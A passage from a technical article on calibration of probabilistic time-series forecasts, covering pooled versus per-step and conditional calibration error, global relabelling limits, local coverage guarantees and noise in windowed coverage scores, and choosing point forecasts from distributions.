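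A path can have a large error at one step and still be accepted if its other errors are small, so the accepted paths don't form a band with a fixed width at each step. With 16 steps and a cutoff of 1.5, a path that matches the forecast exactly at 15 steps can differ at the remaining one by 4.9 times the recent typical error. To include all the accepted paths, a simple band would have to extend that far above and below the forecast at every step.

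## What average coverage hides, and whether a global correction can fix it

Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of all dates (calm) and 3 on the other half (turbulent). If every date gets the same half-width, it must be 2.58 to cover 80% of outcomes overall. That half-width covers 99% of outcomes on calm dates and 61% on turbulent ones, so 39 of every 40 misses come on turbulent dates. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of date apart would use half-widths of 1.28 and 3.84 instead, and reach 80% coverage on both.

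The local intervals have an average width of 5.13, compared with 5.16 for the global ones. Someone who looked only at average coverage and mean width would therefore see almost no difference. At other targets the widths do differ, though not always in favour of the local intervals:

| Target | Global coverage, calm dates | Global coverage, turbulent dates | Mean width, global | Mean width, local |
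|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 28% | 2.16 | 2.70 |
| 80% | 99% | 61% | 5.16 | 5.13 |
| 95% | 100% | 90% | 9.87 | 7.84 |

The Winkler score does differ between the two methods at the 80% target, because it also counts how far outcomes fall outside the interval. The global intervals score 8.42 and the local ones 7.02, a 17% improvement. Almost all of the gain comes from making the intervals narrower on calm dates and wider on turbulent ones.

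The timing of misses may not matter to a shop that loses the same small amount on each one, but it probably matters to a grid operator whose reserve runs short on 39% of turbulent days instead of 20%. Misses also cluster in real data. In the bicycle series that Cho and Matteson examined, the foundation models' own 80% intervals covered 78% to 82% of outcomes overall, but less than 60% in some runs of 100 forecasts.

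### Three errors and their order

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, which appeared in November 2026, measures how much of a model's miscalibration disappears in averages of this kind. It works with quantiles instead of intervals. Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes at step $h$ that fall at or below the predicted $\tau$-quantile. For a calibrated model this share is $\tau$. With $Q$ quantile levels and $H$ steps, the pooled error averages over the steps before taking absolute values:

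$$E_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\tau}\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(p_h(\tau)-\tau\big)\right| .$$

This is the measure that Adler and colleagues used. The per-step error takes absolute values at each step and then averages:

$$E_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big|p_h(\tau)-\tau\big| .$$

The quantile-conditioned error also compares forecasts that have the same predicted value. Write $C_h(\tau)$ for the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile among forecasts in which that quantile takes a particular value. Then

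$$E_{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,\big|C_h(\tau)-\tau\big| .$$

Suppose a model forecasts two steps, and 90% of outcomes fall below its 80% quantile at step 1 but only 70% at step 2. The average is 80%, so the pooled error at this level is zero, while the per-step error is 10 percentage points. We can also split the forecasts at each step into halves with low and high predicted values. If the shares of outcomes below the quantile are 100% and 80% at step 1, and 90% and 50% at step 2, the four errors are 20, 0, 10 and 30 points. The quantile-conditioned error is their average, 15 points.

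The three errors always come in this order,

$$E_{\text{pool}} \le E_{\text{step}} \le E_{\text{cond}},$$

because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Applied to the steps, this gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big(p_h(\tau)-\tau\big)\right| \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big|p_h(\tau)-\tau\big| ,$$

and averaging over the levels proves the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand one, the shares for particular predicted values average to the overall share at that step, so $p_h(\tau)=\mathbb{E}[C_h(\tau)]$. Therefore

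$$\big|p_h(\tau)-\tau\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}[C_h(\tau)-\tau]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\,\big|C_h(\tau)-\tau\big| ,$$

and averaging over steps and levels finishes the proof. The errors are equal when nothing cancels, for example when a model's quantiles are too low at every step and for every predicted value. The study calls $E_{\text{step}}-E_{\text{pool}}$ the horizon gap and $E_{\text{cond}}-E_{\text{step}}$ the conditioning gap.

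### One map for all steps

The relabelling described earlier takes the model's quantile at another level $g(\tau)$ and reports it as the $\tau$-quantile. It uses the same map $g$ at every date and step. The study proves a theorem about what any such map can achieve.

A suitable map can always remove the pooled error, provided the pooled share of outcomes at or below the model's quantile changes continuously with the quantile's level. That share rises from 0 to 1 as the level does, so it equals 80% at some level, and the map reports the quantile at that level as the 80% quantile. If many outcomes have the same value, as with a product that sells nothing on most days, the share can jump past some targets without ever equaling them.

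The per-step error is harder to remove. In the two-step example, if the map picks a higher quantile, the share at step 1 can't fall, so the error there stays at 10 points or more. If it picks a lower quantile, the share at step 2 can't rise, so the error at that step stays at 10 points or more. Whatever the map does, the average error over the two steps is at least 5 points, half the horizon gap of 10.

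The general proof follows the same lines. At a given level, let $S^+$ be the sum of the errors at steps where the share is too high, and $S^-$ the sum of the shortfalls at steps where it is too low. The per-step error is $(S^+ + S^-)/H$ and the pooled error is $|S^+ - S^-|/H$. They differ by $2\min(S^+,S^-)/H$, which is the horizon gap at that level. Moving to a higher quantile leaves a total error of at least $S^+$, and moving to a lower one leaves at least $S^-$. Either way, the per-step error is at least $\min(S^+,S^-)/H$, or half the gap. Averaging over levels gives

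$$E_{\text{step}}\ \text{after relabelling} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(\text{original horizon gap}).$$

The per-step error will often stay well above this floor. To reach 5 points in the example, relabelling would have to correct one step completely without changing the share at the other. If the errors are normal and the model gets only the spread wrong, the best choice is to report the 71% quantile as the 80% one. This corrects step 1 exactly but lowers the share at step 2 to 63%. The per-step error is therefore still 8.3 points, and the pooled error rises from zero to 8.3 points.

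Removing the pooled error can raise the quantile-conditioned error, by almost 50 points in an extreme case. Suppose a model predicts a median of 0 on every date. On half the dates all outcomes lie between −2 and −1, and on the other half 98% lie between 1 and 2, with the rest just below 0. Overall, 51% of outcomes fall below the median, so the pooled error is 1 point. The quantile-conditioned error is also 1 point, because the predicted value is always the same. To get from 51% to 50%, relabelling must use a lower quantile as the median, say the 25% quantile, which the model puts at −1 on the first kind of date and −0.5 on the second. The share of outcomes below the new median is 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. Because the two kinds now have different predicted values, the quantile-conditioned error is 50 points. The forecasts were about as bad before relabelling, but the quantile-conditioned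 error was small because the identical medians caused both kinds of date to be averaged together.

### Fourteen models on 55 datasets

The researchers ran 14 foundation models, without further training, on 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark (a dataset sampled at two frequencies counts as two configurations). The data cover energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. They computed all three errors at nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%. For the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecasts, they then fitted an isotonic relabelling map to the earliest 20% of each dataset's forecasts and tested it on the later ones. The table shows errors in percentage points for eight of the models and the average of all 14, followed by the relative changes after relabelling.

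| Model | Pooled | Per step | Quantile-conditioned | Change, pooled | Change, per step | Change, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | −12% | −4% | −5% |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | −21% | −11% | −10% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
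| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| All 14 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 | −37% | −19% | −15% |

The per-step error was 40% larger than the pooled error on average, and larger in 98% of model-dataset combinations. At the worst step, the average error was about 17 points. The pooled measure also exaggerated the differences between models. TimesFM's pooled error was 48% higher than TiRex's, but its quantile-conditioned error was only 8% higher.

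Average coverage hides more when forecasts are longer. On 21 configurations that allow several horizons, increasing the average horizon from 49 to 737 steps raised the pooled error from 5.6 to 9.7 points and the horizon gap from 1.7 to 4.7.

Some of each gap is noise. With 50 independent forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a per-step error of nearly 5 points by chance, and with 500, about 1.5. Pooling many steps averages out much of this error, so the horizon gap would be positive even if every step were equally reliable. The researchers therefore tested each gap against simulated data without the relevant pattern. Of the 686 combinations they could test, 82% of horizon gaps and 65% of conditioning gaps were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But about half of the average conditioning gap on these data is noise, and removing it reduces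 the gap from 3.1 points to 1.6.

Two other features of the measurements can hide errors or create apparent ones. The estimate of $C_h(\tau)$ uses a curve that can only rise with the predicted value, so it could miss errors that run in the opposite direction. A single very common outcome can also create an apparent error. For example, a perfect forecast of solar power at night puts every quantile at zero. Every outcome then falls at or below every quantile, which counts as an average error of 50 points. Excluding datasets with many repeated values reduced the average conditioning gap only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

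After relabelling, the pooled and per-step errors both fell, but the horizon gap grew by 24%, mostly because the pooled error fell more. For example, if the pooled error is 7 points and the per-step error is 10, close to the averages in the table, cutting them by 37% and 19% leaves 4.4 and 8.1, and the gap grows from 3 to 3.7. Relabelling removed the errors that the steps had in common and left most of the differences between them. The conditioning gap barely changed on average, so the extreme case in the theorem seems to be rare in practice.

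Three other relabelling methods did about as well as isotonic regression, because they all estimate essentially the same curve. Choosing the best method for each dataset in hindsight would have reduced the per-step error in 63% of combinations, compared with 62% for isotonic regression alone. The methods differ mainly in the tails. Without correction, the pooled error at the 1% quantile averaged 7.7 points across four models. When the map was fitted only to levels between 10% and 90%, isotonic regression raised this error to 10.3 points, while Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve and can extend it beyond that range, lowered it to 3.9 points.

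The similarity between past and future data mattered far more. With calibration forecasts drawn at random from the whole period, relabelling cut the pooled error by 67% instead of 37%, and improved the per-step error in 80% of combinations. Much of the pooled error left after the 37% cut therefore comes from series that change over time. Even with this advantage, which no real forecaster has, relabelling cut the quantile-conditioned error by only 24%.

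The 14 models don't include newer ones such as Toto 2.0 and Timestral, whose errors may be smaller.

### Peaks, traffic jams and negative prices

Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution are well calibrated on average, with a pooled error of 1.5 points and a per-step error of 3.2 points. But 27% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile when it predicts a pollution peak, compared with only about 2% when it predicts low pollution. Chronos-T5-Small is similarly miscalibrated on five-minute traffic speeds in Seattle. When it predicts congestion, 29% of speeds exceed its 90% quantile instead of the expected 10%, while for the highest predicted speeds about 4% do.

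In both cases the forecasts are too extreme. Real pollution peaks are often lower than the model predicts, and traffic jams are often milder. The errors at the two ends of the range cancel in the average, and one map can't correct both because it moves the quantiles the same way for high and low predictions. Relabelling reduced the conditioning gap only from 4.1 to 3.8 points for pollution and from 4.0 to 3.8 for traffic. At the pollution peaks, only the lower limit is wrong. About 9% of outcomes there exceed the 90% quantile, close to the intended 10%, so widening every interval wouldn't be the right correction either.

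A conditioning gap is an average over all levels and all predicted values. These examples show that even with a gap of only 4 points, the miss rate at the lower limit can be nearly three times the stated rate during the hours for which a city might issue a health warning.

*Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) tests a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices for each hour of the next day. Its calibration error, the sum of squared gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies at ten levels, was 0.0009 over all prices in 2019 and 2020. For hours with negative prices, which happen when supply exceeds demand, the error was 0.061. The network gave roughly the right probability of a negative price but overestimated how far below zero prices would fall. Relabelling all forecasts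 with one map, refitted every week to the previous six months of forecasts, did not reduce the error for negative prices, which was then 0.064.

Wessel and Allen then divided prices into a negative range and four positive ones, fitted a separate map within each range, and rescaled the total probability of each range to match how often prices fell within it. The error for negative prices fell to 0.005. The CRPS rose from 2.65 to 2.70 euros per megawatt-hour, so the forecasts became slightly less accurate overall. Another method, which makes the correction depend on the original forecast, did worse than no correction on both measures, with an error of 0.129 for negative prices and a CRPS of 2.78.

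This result supports the claim that one map can leave large errors in an important range, but it doesn't directly concern local coverage, because Wessel and Allen group the forecasts by outcome, which nobody knows in advance. A grid operator needs to know how reliable a forecast is when it arrives, before knowing whether the price will be negative.

### A separate correction for each step

The theorem applies only to a single map shared by all steps, but global calibration can also use a separate map for each step. The argument that removes the pooled error then works at every step, so the per-step error can also fall to zero. In the two-step example with normal errors, the correction would replace the 80% quantile with the 71% quantile at step 1 and with the 91% quantile at step 2. Lade and colleagues recommend separate calibration because both the size and the bias of errors differ between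 steps, especially after a series shifts.

The main drawback of step-specific correction is the amount of data it needs. The smallest datasets in the relabelling test have about 50 forecasts, so 20% of them gives only ten errors per step. A share of 80% estimated from ten independent outcomes has a standard error of 13 percentage points, which is larger than most models' initial error. The November 2026 study lists step-specific correction as future work and did not test it, so it is unknown how much of the horizon gap it would remove in practice.

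*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) describes an option that needs less data. It takes the distribution of one-step errors and stretches it for later steps in proportion to the model's estimate of how the error grows. In the first section's constant-noise example, this would give the correct half-widths at steps 2 and 3 without any past errors from those steps. However, it works only if the model estimates the growth correctly. In the two-step example, the model's spread is too wide at step 1 and too narrow at step 2, so the stretched intervals would have the same fault.

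Another argument for global correction is that relabelling helps most for the models with the most error. It removed between 51% and 62% of the pooled error of Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and between 9% and 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, which had less error to begin with. The benefit for a single user can also be large. Relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle from 77% to 91%. The method takes little computation, so a forecaster with enough past errors has little reason not to try it. However, the per-step error did not improve in 38% of combinations, which is a reason to check the result on later data.

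Even so, a correction for each step can remove only errors that depend on the step itself. Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts for Seattle have a pooled error of 0.8 points but a per-step error of 9.8, with gaps of up to 38 points at some of the 48 steps. Relabelling with a single map raised the per-step error on later forecasts from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Separate maps for each step could correct these errors only if all the forecasts start at the same hour, because the errors follow the time of day. If a traffic office issued a new forecast every hour, each step would fall at every time of day. The errors would then cancel within each step, leaving the separate maps nothing to correct. The office would instead need a correction for each hour of the day, which is already a simple kind of local uncertainty.

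Calm and turbulent periods cause the same difficulty, but they don't follow a fixed schedule. If both kinds of date occur at every step, the best fixed half-width for each step still gives too much coverage on calm dates and too little on turbulent ones. Average coverage can even improve while local coverage gets worse, as happened when Cho and Matteson applied ACI to the later steps of the Colorado River forecasts.

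The quantile-conditioned error can also miss this failure. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, suppose the point forecasts have the same distribution on calm and turbulent dates. Grouping forecasts by their predicted quantiles then mixes the two kinds of date in equal parts, and every group has exactly the right share of outcomes below the 10% and 90% quantiles. The quantile-conditioned error is therefore zero at those levels, although the 80% interval between them covers 99% of outcomes on calm dates and 61% on turbulent dates.

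## How far local coverage can be guaranteed and measured

A forecaster could rule out failures like this by guaranteeing 80% coverage after every possible recent past. But nobody can guarantee this with useful intervals without assuming something about the series. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*) each proved a version of this. Forecasters can give some weaker guarantees, but these are hard to check because coverage measured over a short period is noisy.

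### Coverage in every context

Let $X$ be everything the forecaster knows at the forecast origin, $Y$ the outcome and $C(x)$ the interval issued when $X = x$. The full promise is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution of the data and almost every } x .$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result that any method with this guarantee has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$ that has zero probability of occurring exactly. If $X$ is continuous, such as a temperature or a window of electricity readings, that means almost every context.

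The proof relies on a hypothetical second world that a forecaster can't reliably tell from the real one using the data. Suppose the forecaster has 1,000 past cases, and contexts within a tiny margin of today's occur once in a million cases. The second world is identical except that, within this margin, outcomes spread evenly over a range a million units wide. The chance that any of the 1,000 past cases lies within the margin is at most 0.1%, so the data almost always look the same in both worlds and lead to the same interval. To cover 80% of outcomes within the margin in the second world, the interval must be at least 800,000 units wide on average. It must therefore average at least 799,000 units in the real world, even if real outcomes never vary by more than 10 units. The range in the second world could be any size, so no finite average width is enough to guarantee 80% coverage.

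This version of the proof uses independent cases. A guarantee for all time series would have to hold for series of independent cases too, so it has the same problem.

Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use a finite amount of data to guarantee coverage in every context while keeping the average interval width finite. This result doesn't apply to contexts that recur exactly, such as the day of the week. A GARCH model may still have close to 80% coverage after every history of some real series, but no one can guarantee this from the data alone.

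A similar limitation applies to point forecasts. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar results for inference on the conditional mean and median, which point forecasts estimate. Rejecting local uncertainty estimates because they lack an assumption-free guarantee in every context would therefore mean rejecting point forecasts too.

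### Coverage over groups and neighbourhoods

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage within groups of contexts rather than in each individual context. Suppose a forecaster wants 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude solution is to issue 99.5% intervals. Only 0.5% of outcomes fall outside them, so even if all of those belong to the same tenth of cases, that group still has 95% coverage. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can have a substantially smaller average width than the crude solution.

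In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, half of the dates are calm and half are turbulent. To guarantee 80% coverage in every group that contains half of the dates, the crude solution is to issue 90% intervals overall. If all dates share one half-width, it must be about 3.84, which gives 80% coverage on turbulent dates but is three times what calm dates need. The mean width is 7.69, compared with 5.13 for a forecaster who can tell the two kinds of date apart.

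The guarantee requires wide intervals because it must hold for every possible group, even a set of unrelated contexts. The intervals can be narrower if the forecaster chooses the groups in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the contexts into cells and require the target coverage within each one. This needs no assumptions about the shape of the distribution because each cell has a positive probability, so its cases recur. In the simplest version, the forecaster applies split conformal prediction separately to the errors in each cell.

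Dividing forecast errors into more cells leaves fewer in each, so coverage varies more between cells. Three years of hourly electricity forecasts, divided by hour of the day and season, give 96 cells with about 270 errors each. If errors are independent, the true coverage of an 80% interval then varies between cells with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Dividing each cell further into ten temperature bands leaves about 27 errors per cell and raises the standard deviation to 7.4 points. The guarantee also still applies only to the average within each cell, so coverage can differ between calm and turbulent dates in the same cell, just as it can when only overall average coverage is guaranteed.

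A case near the edge of a cell may have more in common with nearby cases in the next cell than with most cases in its own. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider groups made up of all the contexts within some distance of a given one. They modify split conformal prediction to guarantee coverage for such groups, and show that how narrow the intervals can be depends on how complex the class of groups is.

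Getting closer to coverage in every context requires an assumption about the distribution. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution changes smoothly with the context, the cells can shrink as data accumulate, and coverage at every point approaches the target. This result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on the error with, say, 1,000 cases. Their method also guarantees coverage within cells at any sample size, without assuming smoothness, as long as the cases are independent.

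### Guarantees under smoothness

He and Yang give a limit for finite samples in their analysis of TRACK, which weights past errors by how similar their circumstances are to the present. They assume that the series is stationary, that dependence between distant dates fades fast enough, and that the covariates lie in a bounded region with no part that occurs too rarely. They also assume that the distribution of error scores, $F(u \mid x)$, changes smoothly with the covariates:

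$$\big|F(u \mid x) - F(u \mid x')\big| \le K\,\|x - x'\|^{\zeta}, \qquad 0 < \zeta \le 1 .$$

With a fixed $K$, this excludes the second world in the proof above, where the distribution changes completely within a tiny margin. For $n$ past scores, $d$ covariates and a radius $r$ within which past cases count as similar, He and Yang prove that

$$\big|\text{coverage at } x - (1-\alpha)\big| \le C_x\left\{ r^{\zeta} + \sqrt{\frac{r^{-d} + D}{n}} \right\}.$$

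The term $r^\zeta$ is the bias from using cases that differ from the present one, and it grows with the radius. The term $r^{-d}/n$ reflects noise, and it shrinks as the radius grows, because a larger neighbourhood contains more cases. $D$ is the span of dates that enter a single score. A long span means that neighbouring scores share much of their data, so $n$ scores may contain less information than $n$ independent ones. The best radius gives a bound proportional to

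$$n^{-\zeta/(2\zeta+d)} + \sqrt{D/n}.$$

If $\zeta = 1$, halving the left-hand term takes 8 times as many scores with one covariate, 16 times with two and 128 times with five.

Memory and horizon enter through $D$. For one-step intervals, $D$ equals the forecaster's memory $L$, the number of past dates that each forecast uses. For a region that covers a whole path of $H$ steps, it is

$$D = L + M + 2H - 2,$$

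where $M$ is the number of dates in the rolling average that rescales the errors. The horizon counts twice because each score needs the outcomes of the whole path, and the rolling average needs forecasts issued up to $H$ steps before their outcomes. If $L$ and $M$ are both 100, going from 1 step to 16 raises $D$ from 200 to 230, while doubling the memory at 1 step raises it to 300. With 5,000 dates, the term $\sqrt{D/n}$ is 0.204 at $D=200$, 0.220 at $D=230$ and 0.253 at $D=300$.

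The constant $C_x$ is unknown and can differ between contexts, so these values are not coverage errors. The bound shows how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, but a user can't tell from it whether coverage is off by 2 percentage points or 20. He and Yang's separate bound for groups has a similar limitation. It is also inversely proportional to the group's probability, so it is ten times as large for a group that makes up a tenth of all cases as for the whole population.

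He and Yang also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate across all scoring rules with span $D$ and all series that meet the assumptions. This lower limit applies to the probability that the outcome falls in only one of the two intervals, estimated or ideal. Coverage error can be smaller, because outcomes the estimated interval wrongly includes can offset those it wrongly excludes.

A long span doesn't always make the overlap term large. He and Yang construct rules with the same $D$ for which this term ranges from $\sqrt{D/n}$ down to $\sqrt{1/n}$. For example, a forecast that repeats the value from 100 days ago has a span of 100, but its errors on two consecutive days use entirely different values. The overlap term depends on how much neighbouring scores have in common as well as on how far back they reach.

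One of He and Yang's simulations shows what can happen when an assumption fails. Its single covariate is normally distributed, so extreme values are rare and have few similar past cases. The noise follows a GARCH process, and the point forecasts come from a random forest. The table shows the coverage of one-step 90% intervals in three equal parts of the covariate's observed range.

| Covariate | ACI | TRACK | TRACK with absolute errors |
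|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| Middle | 95.0% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| High | 55.5% | 83.5% | 86.9% |

TRACK's coverage was much more even than ACI's, but it was still below target at both ends. Having few similar cases also occasionally made its joint regions for three steps extremely wide, because a single extreme score can then dominate. The average size of these regions, measured as a width per step, was 113, compared with a median of 32.

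### How noisy local coverage is

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals are perfect, so that each has a 90% chance of containing the outcome whatever happened before. Coverage over one day of 24 hourly outcomes still varies, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{24}} = 0.061,$$

or about 6 percentage points. On about one day in five, coverage is 83% or lower. Only 56% of days reach the 90% target, because this takes at least 22 hits out of 24.

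This changes the meaning of the scores that Sanchela and Anand report. With ACI, 61% of 24-outcome windows reached the target, which is more than a perfect forecaster would achieve. The share of adequate windows can rise as local calibration gets worse, because the same number of misses, clustered in a few very bad windows, leaves more of the others adequate. In the extreme case, a forecaster that missed every outcome on one day in ten and none on the other days would score 90%.

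The average shortfall below the target is more informative because it takes into account how far coverage falls in bad windows. A perfect forecaster would have an average shortfall of 2.5 points. ACI's was between 3 and 6 points on the nine energy datasets, so only the excess of 0.5 to 3.5 points needed correcting.

The same problem affects the measure that Cho and Matteson use, the root mean squared gap between the target and coverage in runs of 100 consecutive forecasts. For perfect 80% intervals with independent misses, it would be

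$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points. On the bicycle data at steps 1 to 4, the uncorrected foundation models scored 7.3 to 8.3 points, and VCPI, the correction based on GARCH, scored 4.5 to 5.1. Noise and real variation add as squares, so removing 4 points of noise leaves 6.1 to 7.3 points for the uncorrected models and 2.1 to 3.2 for VCPI. By this calculation VCPI removed 54% to 66% of the real error in local coverage, whereas the raw scores fell by only 35% to 39%. With a 90% target, a perfect forecaster would score 3.0, and VCPI scored 3.0 to 3.6.

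Scores this close to the noise can't show how much error remains. A 1,000-day test period contains only ten separate 100-day windows, so even a perfect forecaster's score would vary between such periods with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

### Overlapping errors raise the floor

The figure of 4 points assumes that misses are independent. That is right for perfect one-step intervals, but the figure is usually too low for later steps, where errors from neighbouring origins share noise. At step 16, one shock can affect 16 consecutive forecasts, all made before it occurred.

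The constant-noise series from the first section shows the size of the effect. Even if the forecaster knows the exact rule and issues perfect 80% intervals, misses at the same step cluster. The expected scores over 100-forecast windows are then:

| Horizon step | Perfect forecaster's score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 7.3 |

The average over steps 1 to 4 is 4.9 points, the same as VCPI's average on the bicycle data, so the remaining 2 to 3 points calculated above could be noise too. The match doesn't prove that VCPI is perfect, because the bicycle errors may be less persistent than this series.

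At steps 9 to 16 on the bicycle data, the uncorrected models scored 8.0 to 9.6 points and VCPI scored 7.7 to 8.5, so much of the increase with the horizon may come from overlap. VCPI covered about 85% of outcomes at these steps. A constant 5-point excess in coverage combined with 7 points of noise would give a score of 8.6, so VCPI's scores are consistent with intervals that are always slightly too wide but respond well to local conditions.

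Keeping only every sixteenth forecast would remove the overlap, but a 100-day window would then contain six or seven forecasts, and its coverage would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A better benchmark is the score of a simulated perfect forecaster on a series with similar persistence.

### An example with selected windows

Sanchela and Anand use a recurrent network's wind power forecasts to show how coverage can fail locally. The network's 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 hours, but only 54.7% in a selection of 24-hour windows. Some of this gap could come from the selection, since any forecaster has low coverage in its worst windows.

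The same period contains 41 separate 24-hour windows. With a perfect forecaster, the worst window would have about 75% coverage on average, and the worst eight about 81%. Starting the windows at the least favourable hours could probably lower the figure for eight windows into the high 70s. Selecting the worst eight windows could therefore explain a drop of 10 to 15 points, but not a drop of 35 points.

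If the windows don't overlap, coverage of 54.7% requires at least eight of them. With eight windows, or 192 hours, it means 105 hits and 87 misses. The network missed only 98 outcomes in the whole 1,000 hours, so if the windows come from that period, they contain nearly all of its misses, and coverage in the remaining hours was almost 99%. Independent misses would almost never produce this pattern, so the example is good evidence that misses clustered.

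The selected windows show that severe failures can happen, but they are poor evidence of how bad a typical day is. On three of the wind series that Sanchela and Anand studied, the same kind of network, without correction, covered between 89% and 92% of outcomes overall. Across all windows in the test period, the shortfall averaged between 2 and 4 percentage points. If misses were independent, the same overall coverage would give an average shortfall of 1.5 to 3 points. These averages suggest that severe failures were uncommon on those series.

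### Choosing a window

Longer windows reduce noise but can hide the failures they are used to detect. Suppose the calm and turbulent dates in the earlier example alternate in runs of 50 days. One-step intervals with a fixed half-width then cover 99% of outcomes in calm runs and 61% in turbulent runs. The table compares the expected score of a forecaster using these intervals with that of a perfect forecaster.

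| Window length | Perfect forecaster | Fixed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12.6 | 20.9 |
| 25 days | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 50 days | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 days | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With windows of 25 or 50 days, the fixed half-width scores about twice as badly as the perfect forecaster. With 100 days, it scores better than the perfect forecaster, because every window contains 50 calm and 50 turbulent dates and its errors in the two periods cancel. A 10-day window follows the changes most closely, but its noise is larger relative to the difference between the two scores.

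Detecting a small coverage failure requires a long window. To detect a shortfall of 5 points at two standard deviations, a user needs about 144 independent outcomes for a 90% interval and 256 for an 80% interval. With daily forecasts, 256 outcomes take more than eight months to collect, and conditions may change several times in that period. With a 24-hour window, a user can reliably detect only failures of 12 points or more.

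A user can group dates by something known at the forecast origin, such as the size of recent errors, instead of grouping consecutive dates. This puts turbulent periods that were months apart into the same group and would separate the two kinds of date in the example. If a 1,000-day test is divided into five equal groups, each has 200 dates, and the standard deviation of an 80% interval's coverage within a group is 2.8 percentage points if misses are independent. Choosing between many small groups and a few large ones involves the same trade-off between noise and bias as choosing TRACK's radius. The user has to choose the groups before looking at where the misses fell to avoid the selection problem in the wind example.

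## Point error that comes from reducing a distribution to one number

Coverage, whether local or average, doesn't measure point accuracy, and many users of a probabilistic forecaster still need a single number for each step. Even a model that has learned the correct distribution can lose accuracy when someone reduces that distribution to one number. This loss is easy to mistake for an effect of learning to estimate uncertainty, which can also make point forecasts less accurate, as the next section explains.

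### Matching the number to the score

For a future value $Y$ and any reported number $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c\big)^2 .$$

The expected squared error of a point forecast $c$ is the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between $c$ and the mean, so the mean minimizes it. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level, so the median minimizes expected absolute error.

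In a symmetric distribution the mean and median are equal, so both give the same point forecast. But if tomorrow's river flow is lognormal, and its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the flow has a median of 1, a mean of $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ and a variance of $e(e-1) \approx 4.67$.

| Reported number | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1.65 | 4.67 | 1.26 |
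| Median, 1.00 | 5.09 | 1.13 |

Reporting the median raises the MSE by 9%, and reporting the mean raises the MAE by 12%, even though the distribution is exactly right in both cases.

For lognormal values, reporting the median instead of the mean raises the MSE by at most about 9%. The increase is about 1.5% if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.25 and 1.4% if it is 2, because the variance eventually grows faster than the squared gap between mean and median. The increase can be larger for other distributions. If a shop sells nothing on 60% of days and ten units on the rest, the median is 0 and the mean is 4, and reporting the median raises the MSE from 24 to 40. The mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so reporting the median can at most double the MSE.

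Models that output only one number can have the same problem. Training a network with squared error on the logarithm of the flow and then exponentiating its output gives a forecast of $e^0 = 1$, the median.

An uninformed forecaster can even rank first under a mismatched score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a value from a GARCH process. A "statistician" knew each day's variance and reported that day's exact mean, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The values are so skewed that each day's median is only 45% of its mean. When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge reported the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86,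 though the squared error would have risen by 15%.

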